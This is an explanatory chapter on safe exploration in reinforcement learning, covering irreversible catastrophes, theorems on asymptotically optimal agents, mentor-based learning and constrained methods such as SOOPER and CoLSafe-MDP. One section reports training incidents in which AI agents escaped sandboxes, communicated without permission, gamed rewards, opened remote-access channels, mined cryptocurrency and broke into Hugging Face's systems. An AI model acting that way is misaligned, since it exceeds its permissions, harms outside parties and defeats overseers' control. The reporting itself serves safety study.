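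*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside help, training mainly reweights answers the model already samples. That is true of each update, but improvement on easier questions can make a solution to a harder one more likely. Suppose such a solution starts with a probability of one in a million. About one in 125,000 groups of eight answers would contain it, and a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly miss it. If training on other questions raised its probability to 10%, the solution would appear in the same test as a new ability, though the base model could in principle already have produced it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore warns against treating pass rates at large k (many attempts per question) as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

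## What can exploration cost when mistakes cannot be undone?

A delivery robot that rolls into an open stairwell to see what is there may never move again. In contrast, a language model that fails a maths question 256 times can try again because its wrong answers don't change the question, and an Atari game restarts when the player loses.

Most of the guarantees in earlier sections assume that accidents like the robot's can't happen. In a bandit, no action changes later rounds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain that for longer tasks, theorists typically assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy.

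Without such an assumption, methods that explore well can be dangerous. R-max, which is optimistic about untried actions, would send the robot to the stairwell because the robot had never been there. Under R-max's guarantee, the fall might count as a single mistake.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each exploratory step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible loss, and an agent explores on 1% of a million steps. It takes about 10,000 exploratory steps, and the probability that it escapes the loss is

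(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 0.37.

After ten million steps at the same rate, the probability is about 1 in 22,000.

Exploring less often postpones the loss. If the agent explores with probability 1/n at step n, it takes only about 14 exploratory steps in the first million, with a total risk of about 0.14%. The loss is still certain eventually if the danger of each exploratory step stays the same, but it becomes more likely than not only after a number of steps that is about 3,000 digits long. If the agent explores with probability 1/n², the total risk never reaches 0.02%, but exploration that fades this fast can leave the agent stuck on a worse action.

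The agent can't easily measure the risk from its own experience, because an agent that is still running has never suffered the loss. If the risk were 3 in 10,000 per exploratory step, the agent would have a 5% chance of taking 10,000 such steps unharmed. A clean record of that length therefore doesn't rule out a risk that high. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent may be able to detect some close calls, but that it is unrealistic to expect it to observe the exact probability of a catastrophe.

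### An agent that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about agents that can learn to do well almost anywhere. The agent's environment never restarts and may never return to the same state. The agent knows only that the environment is *computable*, meaning a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from the history so far and the latest action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of future rewards.

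An agent with policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

V*(h<sub>t</sub>) − V<sup>π</sup>(h<sub>t</sub>) → 0 with probability 1.

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the history up to time t, V<sup>π</sup> is the value of the agent's policy from that point on, and V* is the best value any policy could achieve from there. This standard does not penalize past accidents. If the robot at the bottom of the stairwell gets no reward whatever it does, its gap is zero and it counts as optimal.

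The theorem concerns *events*, which are sets of complete histories, such as all the histories in which the agent is destroyed. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if both of these conditions hold:

- A program can recognise some kind of situation that keeps recurring forever.
- Some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from any such situation, would cause the event with a probability above some fixed ε > 0.

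If no such situation and policy exist, the event *becomes inaccessible*.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching 1 (the "No Heaven" assumption). The agent can receive the maximum reward again and again, but it can't reach a point from which it gets nearly the maximum all the time.

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The theorem implies that such an agent either gets destroyed or eventually loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated".

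The main step in the proof is to show that, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must follow every computable policy, for any chosen number of steps, infinitely often. Suppose instead that the robot keeps passing the stairwell but enters it only five times, surviving each time. Now imagine a second environment, also computable, that behaves exactly like the real one until the robot enters a sixth time, after which every reward is 1 forever. The robot's record is equally probable in both environments, so the robot would also stop after five attempts in the second one.

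In the second environment, a sixth attempt has a value of 1. The No Heaven assumption keeps the value of the robot's own policy below 1, so the gap between the two values never closes. This contradicts the assumption that the robot becomes optimal in every computable environment, so it must make a sixth attempt and, by the same reasoning, a seventh.

The theorem then follows from the same arithmetic as before. If the robot's destruction remains accessible, the robot makes infinitely many separate attempts at a policy that destroys it with probability at least ε. The chance that it survives N attempts is at most (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, which shrinks to zero as N grows.

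Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average over time. For these agents, an event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. The conclusions apply to three existing agents designed for general environments, including one that uses Thompson sampling, even without the No Heaven assumption.

### How far does the theorem reach?

The proof works because the agent can't rule out that a sixth fall would lead to paradise. R-max can rule this out because its aim is narrower. It only has to do well in finite Markov decision processes, where the outcome probabilities of an action never change, so it can stop trying the stairwell after m attempts, though it may not survive that many.

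An event can also become inaccessible without limiting the robot much, as when a railing around the stairwell prevents a fall. Cohen and colleagues say that "incapacitated" is the wrong word for a chess program that can't destroy itself. They argue that it fits an advanced agent in the real world, such as an autopilot, because such an agent would have to lose many of its ordinary abilities before it could no longer cause its own destruction. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the destruction could come too late to matter in practice.

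An agent can avoid this result by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by how plausible they are. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring once the risk no longer seems worthwhile.

They illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. At the start, the agent assigns probability 1/4 to the second action giving 1 immediately and 1/2 to it never doing so. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once and returning to the first if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises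 to about 99%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stays with the first action permanently, despite a chance of about 1% that it is missing something better.

### Why low average regret is the wrong target

In this field, an agent usually counts as successful if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent can meet this standard while making any number of serious mistakes, provided they become rare enough.

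In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the *product* of the payoffs. Suppose an agent takes a 5% risk of catastrophe in √T of T rounds, although a perfectly safe policy is available throughout.

| Rounds | Risky rounds | Average regret per round | Chance of no catastrophe |
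|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

The average improves tenfold with each row, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls almost to zero. To keep that chance high, the agent must limit the *total* risk over all rounds.

### Can a few questions replace trying?

If an agent can learn about an action only by trying it, no method can make the first try safe. Plaut and colleagues therefore let their agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the difference between two products:

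R<sub>T</sub> = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe).

The agent can also reuse a mentor's action in similar situations. If the action is safe in one situation, using it in another at distance d adds at most L × d to the risk, where L is a constant.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches its maximum of 1 as T grows. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe while the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

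The proof uses situations numbered from 0 to 1, each equally likely, and two possible actions. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is safe in each. With L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, falling to zero at its edges. The risk therefore changes gradually, but an answer about one section gives no information about the next.

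Suppose an agent faces a million situations, divided equally into 10,000 sections, and can ask 1,000 questions. It learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. If half of its guesses in the other 9,000 sections are wrong, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. If each carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e<sup>−11.25</sup>, or 1 in 77,000, even though no single choice is very dangerous.

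With a million sections, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if it chose wrongly every time. With fewer than 1,000, the agent could ask about every section. The proof uses a number in between, which always exists for large T if the number of questions grows more slowly than T.

This is a worst case, because the mentor's choices are set by coin tosses and have no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues also prove that an agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

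### Who bears the cost?

In these theorems, the agent that explores also suffers the harm from its mistakes. When an agent makes decisions about people, the harm often falls on someone else. A doctor whose experimental treatment fails can go on to the next patient and keep learning, but the first patient may not get another chance. A bandit model describes the doctor's position, treating each patient as a new round and a death as one lost reward.

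In the earlier example of Thompson's method, the two treatments have expected success rates of 67% and 50%. Giving the next patient the second treatment to learn about it lowers that patient's expected chance of success by 17 percentage points, and mainly benefits later patients. Bastani and colleagues warn that it may be unethical to choose a treatment other than the one that looks best for a particular patient.

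A common answer in medicine is to run a trial only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called *equipoise*, and only with patients who agree to take part. But results can end this uncertainty as they come in, so a trial may have to stop before it has measured the effect precisely.

Online platforms face a milder version of the problem. If a shop recommends an untested product, the current customer risks a bad purchase, while later customers benefit from the review. Slivkins and colleagues note that this burden may be considered unfair. A platform also can't force anyone to buy and review new products. It can give people reasons to do so, but that adds cost and complexity.

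Some of the platform's own losses may be permanent. Bastani and colleagues give the example of an inappropriate advertisement that drives a potential customer away for good. If the platform measures only clicks, it will record one missing click and greatly underestimate the loss.

### The cost of never comparing

Avoiding experiments can also do lasting harm. Suppose 50% of a hospital's patients recover under its routine treatment, and 60% would recover under an untested alternative. If the hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, 100 fewer recover each year than would with the alternative. The hospital can't detect this loss from its records, because none of its patients received the alternative.

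A trial could give the routine treatment and the alternative to 400 patients each. The standard error of the difference in recovery rates would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the trial would usually detect a true difference of 10 points. If the alternative turned out to be 10 points worse, about 40 fewer patients would recover, but this loss would happen only once. Running the trial increases the expected total number of recoveries if the alternative is about as likely to be 10 points better as 10 points worse, but the 40 patients who would have recovered on the routine treatment get nothing in return.

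Not exploring can also harm a small group, such as the few warfarin patients who needed the high dose that the greedy agent never gave. The Greedy-First check of Bastani and colleagues at least reveals such gaps, and a doctor can then assign some patients to the neglected treatment at random or decide to drop it.

Suppose an experiment has a probability p of ending all future reward and a probability q of revealing a way to earn 10% more forever. It is worthwhile on average only if 0.1 × q is greater than p. A 1 in 10,000 risk of total loss therefore requires more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an improvement. A longer future doesn't change this threshold, because it increases the possible gain and loss in the same proportion. As the agent runs out of promising things to try, q falls, but p may stay the same.

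### When an agent in training affects the outside world

Developers often train AI agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment that they can wipe and restart. Restarting undoes an agent's mistakes only if their effects stay inside the sandbox.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the developers of an AI agent called ROME, describes unexpected actions the agent took during training. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but then matched the times of the alerts to training episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In one instance, the agent had opened a remote-access channel to an outside computer. It had also diverted computing power from training to mine cryptocurrency.

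The agent's instructions did not include any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The developers describe the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of using tools autonomously under reinforcement learning, and do not attribute it to exploration.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later, larger case. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models. Many of the training environments were not supposed to let agents access the internet or communicate with each other, but the agents found ways to do both. In early July, their activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. Later that month, while OpenAI was evaluating the models rather than training them, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

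OpenAI identified four contributing patterns: the agents earned rewards in unintended ways, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Exploration isn't on this list. In one training run, attempts to find hidden files and probe system settings became more common, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the later breach. Reinforcement learning makes such an action more likely if it earns a reward, whatever first led the agent to try it.

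In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company, in its incident report, linked the pause to a separate escape from a restricted training environment on September 20. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were by then investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, from both internal testing and the real world. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had better safeguards and alignment.

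## How can an agent explore while limiting harm?

An agent that can learn about an action only by trying it can't ensure that the first try is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) adds that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the environment works.

Knowledge of the dangers therefore has to come from another source. If the designers have a cautious policy that they trust, the agent can explore as long as it can still fall back on that policy. If they know that similar actions carry similar risks, the agent can start with actions known to be safe and gradually try slightly different ones. The agent can also make its worst mistakes in a simulator, where they do no damage, and a mentor can show it what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Many methods combine several of these sources.

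### A budget for harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives the agent a cost c as well as a reward r at each step. For a delivery robot, the cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

E<sub>π</sub>[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>]

among the policies that satisfy

E<sub>π</sub>[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> c<sub>t</sub>] ≤ d.

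The budget d is the highest total cost per episode that the designers will accept on average.

With a penalty of 5 points per collision, the robot would still collide with someone to gain 6 points of reward. A separate budget rules out any policy whose expected cost is above d, however much reward it earns.

Many methods for such problems guarantee only that the final policy will stay within the budget. Safe exploration requires the policy to stay within it in every training episode. Even then, the budget limits only the average harm per episode, so small risks add up over many episodes. If a crash counts as 1 and nothing else counts as harm, a budget of 0.01 allows a 63% chance of at least one crash in 100 episodes.

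### Falling back on a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that stays within the budget but earns little. Their method, SOOPER, works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of models to predict what each action will lead to, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.
2. Before each action, estimate the cost of taking it and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. Add a penalty for uncertainty, so that the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.
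3. Add this estimate to the cost so far. If the total is below d, take the action.
4. Otherwise, hand over to the cautious policy.
5. After the episode, retrain the models on the new data and use them to plan a better policy.

If C<sub>t</sub> is the cost so far and W is the pessimistic estimate, the test in step 3 is

C<sub>t</sub> + γ<sup>t</sup> × W(s<sub>t</sub>,a<sub>t</sub>) < d.

Here is an example for a robot with a budget of 10 and no discounting.

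| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic estimate for the proposed action and the cautious policy after it | Total | Which policy acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | New |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | New |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | New |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 | Cautious |

At step 4 the proposed action would take the total over the budget, so the robot switches to the cautious policy. This keeps the expected total within the budget, because the estimate of 6 at step 3 covered both the action at that step and everything the cautious policy would do afterwards. The action cost 2, which leaves at most 4 for the cautious policy and a total of at most 9. These are expected costs, so an unlucky episode can still go over the budget.

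The robot can go further as it learns. Suppose half of the estimate of 6 at step 4 was a penalty for uncertainty. If more data reduced this penalty from 3 to 1, the total would be 9, and the robot could take the action it had to reject before.

SOOPER can try reckless plans safely inside its models. An imagined episode ends where the real robot would hand control to the cautious policy, and the planner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. The planner therefore learns to avoid a handover when doing so brings more reward. It also receives a bonus for uncertainty, which leads the robot to gather data that make the cost estimates less pessimistic. Several earlier methods explored without regard to reward before looking for a good policy, so they could perform badly throughout the exploration phase.

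Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode. Its regret over N episodes grows at most in proportion to Γ<sup>7/2</sup>√N, where Γ again measures how hard the environment is to learn. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The noise follows a normal distribution.
- The environment has limited complexity, and the agent knows how sharply outcomes, rewards and costs can change.
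- The models' uncertainty estimates are reliable.
- The cautious policy stays within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

The last assumption is hard to meet if the cautious policy comes from a simulator, because the designers have to state how far the simulator might be from reality. If the true gap is larger, the fallback policy may itself be unsafe. The agent also resets after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave agents that never reset to future work.

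In tests on five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training, even though the cautious policy had been trained under different physics from those the agent then faced. On each task, it earned about as much reward as, or more than, any other method that stayed within the budget. It also beat the alternatives when the cautious policy was trained on two million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

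In the hardware test, a remote-controlled racing car had to reach a goal behind three tires and chose an action 60 times a second. The cautious policy came from a physics-based simulator. Over five training runs on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward while keeping the measured cost within the budget.

### Expanding a safe region

*Safe Bayesian optimisation* starts from a few settings known to be safe and tests others only once the data show, with high confidence, that they are safe. Suppose an engineer wants to find the best speed for a machine that breaks if it vibrates too much. The safety margin is how far the vibration stays below the breaking point, and the engineer knows that this margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of speed. At speed 10, measurements show a margin of at least 4. The margin at speed 12 must be at least 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so every speed from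 10 to 12 is safe. If a test at 12 shows a margin of at least 3, speeds up to 13.5 become safe to test.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, write this rule as

l(s′) − L × (distance from s to s′) ≥ h,

where s′ is already in the safe set, l(s′) is a lower confidence bound on its safety, L limits how fast safety can change, and h is the minimum acceptable safety. If the inequality holds, s is safe as well.

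The method can't cross a dangerous gap. If the machine breaks at speeds between 14 and 15 but runs smoothly at 16, the safe steps shrink towards zero as the speed approaches 14, and the engineer never learns about 16. The method also fails if L is too small. If the margin could really change by 4 per unit, the first test at 12 might break the machine.

An agent that moves around needs a safe route as well as a safe destination. The floor of a crater may be safe ground for a Mars rover, but the rover shouldn't drive in if it can't get out again. CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm by Murali and colleagues, therefore adds a place to the safe set only if the rover can reach it and return without leaving safe ground. It also keeps a list of places that might be safe. The rover travels to the point on the edge of the safe set where it is least certain about safety and takes a measurement there. Once the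 remaining uncertainty is small enough, it starts to maximise reward.

Earlier methods of this kind used a statistical model called a Gaussian process. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. CoLSafe-MDP instead uses a weighted average of nearby measurements, and the time needed to update it doesn't grow with the amount of data. However, averaging introduces an error that more data can't remove. For example, if safety changes by up to 0.5 per metre and the average covers a radius of one metre, the estimate can be off by 0.5. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many safe places as the Gaussian-process method, ran much faster, and never entered an unsafe place.

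Vignola and colleagues take a third approach with SBSRL. Their agent draws a set of complete models at random and accepts a policy only if it stays within the budget under all of them. If at least one of the models is close to the truth, the policy will also be safe in reality. If each draw has a 1% chance of being close enough, it takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance that at least one is. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance, it takes about three million. Vignola and colleagues prove a bound of this kind but find that far fewer models are enough in practice.

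SBSRL requires each policy to gather a minimum amount of information, rather than adding a bonus for exploration. As long as the policy that looks best already meets this requirement, the agent follows it.

| Method | What it needs at the start | What it guarantees with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model | Expected cost within the budget in every episode |
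| CoLSafe-MDP | Some safe places, a limit on how fast safety changes, and knowledge of where each move leads | No visit to an unsafe place |
| SBSRL | A rough model with a known maximum error, and at least one policy that is safe despite that error | Expected cost within the budget in every episode |

CoLSafe-MDP gives the strongest protection against irreversible harm, because its limit applies to every step rather than to an average. But it must be given in advance where each move leads, so it learns which places are dangerous and which are rewarding, not what its moves do. SOOPER and SBSRL learn how the environment responds to their actions, but their practical versions rely on neural-network ensembles, which can fail if all the models share a mistake, as they did on the slippery floor.

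### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent must eventually try everything if it is to do well in every computable environment. They propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee normally takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, and occasionally lets the mentor choose instead. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designers must trust them not to cause a disaster.

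Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its probability of deferring is

β = Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × G<sub>m,k</sub>},

where m runs over all positive whole numbers and k from 0 to m − 1. G<sub>m,k</sub> is the amount of information that, k steps ago, Mentee expected to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. That includes information about the mentor's habits as well as the environment. The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights add up to 1, so β never exceeds 1. Looking back k steps makes Mentee more likely to keep deferring once it has started, which matters when it takes several steps in a row to discover something.

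Cohen and colleagues prove that β shrinks to zero because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, which leaves only a finite amount of information to gain. They also prove that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, provided that the weight given to the distant future stays limited.

This comparison, like strong asymptotic optimality, doesn't count past accidents against the agent. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee explores safely but acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while exploiting, if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen.

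An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves. Those three kept exploring until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to its mentor on only about 6.7% of its steps.

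Plaut and colleagues use a simpler test for when to ask. Their 2024 algorithm does the following:

1. Predict what the mentor would do in the current situation.
2. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked because things were unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If it is similar enough, take the predicted action.
4. Otherwise, ask the mentor, copy the answer and remember it.

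The agent also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions.

With this approach, the agent makes few mistakes if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. Each mistake is small because the mentor has approved the same action in a similar situation.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general proof with different rates. Suppose a single number describes each situation, risk changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between situations, and the agent faces a million situations. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the agent asks for help about 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk. The total added risk is at most about 3%, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the number of situations grows.

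The 2025 paper also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. The agent and the mentor start in the same state, and each then follows its own path. If the agent ruins its prospects at the first step and the mentor doesn't, the agent's regret includes everything it loses afterwards. This is a stricter comparison than Mentee's. Plaut and colleagues prove that both this regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

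T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>,

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Both therefore become negligible relative to T in the long run, but the long run can be very long. Over a million steps, again without the other factors, the agent asks about 10% of the time with two features and 53% of the time with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which is an unsolved problem in its own right.

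An agent that only copies its mentor, as in the model of Plaut and colleagues, doesn't learn the effects of actions. If the mentor always takes the highway, so does the agent, and neither discovers that the back road is better. Mentee can do better than its mentor because it observes rewards and can compare the results when the mentor varies their actions. Kosoy proved a related result in 2019 for environments with a limited number of states. Kosoy's agent takes an action only where it has seen the mentor take it, and its reward still approaches the best possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

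### When a safety limit hides a good plan

A strict limit can also prevent an agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be acceptable. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it fails at most 5% of the time. A plan that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 5.1% chance of succeeding 58 times in a row and a 4.8% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan is acceptable therefore takes at least 59 trials, even if none of them fail.

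*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a wargame simulator. In each simulated mission, a learning program picks one of 8,640 plans for an air strike, and it can always choose not to launch. A mission breaks a limit if too few crewed aircraft survive, one returns with too little fuel, or one enters closed airspace. The aim is to keep the share of missions that break a limit to at most 5% in each of five scenarios. The paper also tests methods that limit only the average across scenarios. In one run, such a method broke a limit in 3.4% of test missions overall but in 17% of those in one scenario.

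The paper's own learner can freely use any plan that five risk predictors all rate at 5% or less. It can try other plans in a scenario only while fewer than about 5% of its missions there have broken limits, so each violation stops this exploration for about 20 missions in that scenario. This learner and an unconstrained one each had three training runs of 8,000 missions.

| | Unconstrained learner | Rationed learner |
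|---|---|---|
| Training missions that broke a limit | 35–54% | 4% |
| Test missions that broke a limit | 44% | 0.5% |
| Average test reward | 0.686 | 0.574 |
| Cases in which its plan went ahead with the attack, out of 15 | 15 | 11 |

The 15 cases are the five scenarios in each of the three runs. The rationed learner earned an average reward of 0.690 in the ten cases where its plan achieved something, compared with 0.692 for the unconstrained learner. Nearly all the reward it lost came from cases where it did not attack or attacked without effect.

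In one scenario, the learner missed a good plan in two of three runs. It could explore in 1,200 missions, so its ration allowed about 60 violations. In those two runs, it attacked in only 58 and 64 of the missions, and 55 and 54 of the attacks broke a limit. That left 3 and 10 successes, far short of 59, and the learner settled on never launching. In the third run, its early exploration happened to lead to an acceptable plan. It attacked in 301 exploratory missions, 46 of which broke a limit, and then in 397 of 400 further missions without a violation. That plan earned 0.716 in the final test, while never launching earned 0.336.

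The unconstrained learner found the same plan in two of its three runs, but only after a period in which about two thirds of its missions in that scenario broke a limit. In the third, it settled on a plan that broke a limit in 192 of 200 test missions. Removing the ration therefore made the good plan easier to find but did not guarantee that the learner would find it.

Bagci and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards plans whose risk is most uncertain, instead of drawing plans from the current policy. More missions might also help, since the ration grows with the number of missions. Small steps from a safe plan might have been less useful here, because plans that look similar can carry very different risks. The plan that failed 192 times used the same route as the good one, but at a higher altitude and with a supporting flight.

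No real aircraft were at risk in these missions, so the ration prevented only simulated losses. A learner could instead fail as often as it needed to in the simulator, pick a promising plan and put that plan through a separate safety test. The strict limit would apply only outside the simulator. This works to the extent that the simulator models the risks accurately. Where no good simulator exists, the ration protects against real losses.

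This kind of failure doesn't show up in a safety record, because a learner that never launches has no violations. Bagci and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a system declines to act and what its plans achieve, alongside its violations. They also distinguish between finding that no acceptable plan exists and not having certified one yet, because further simulation can help only in the second case.
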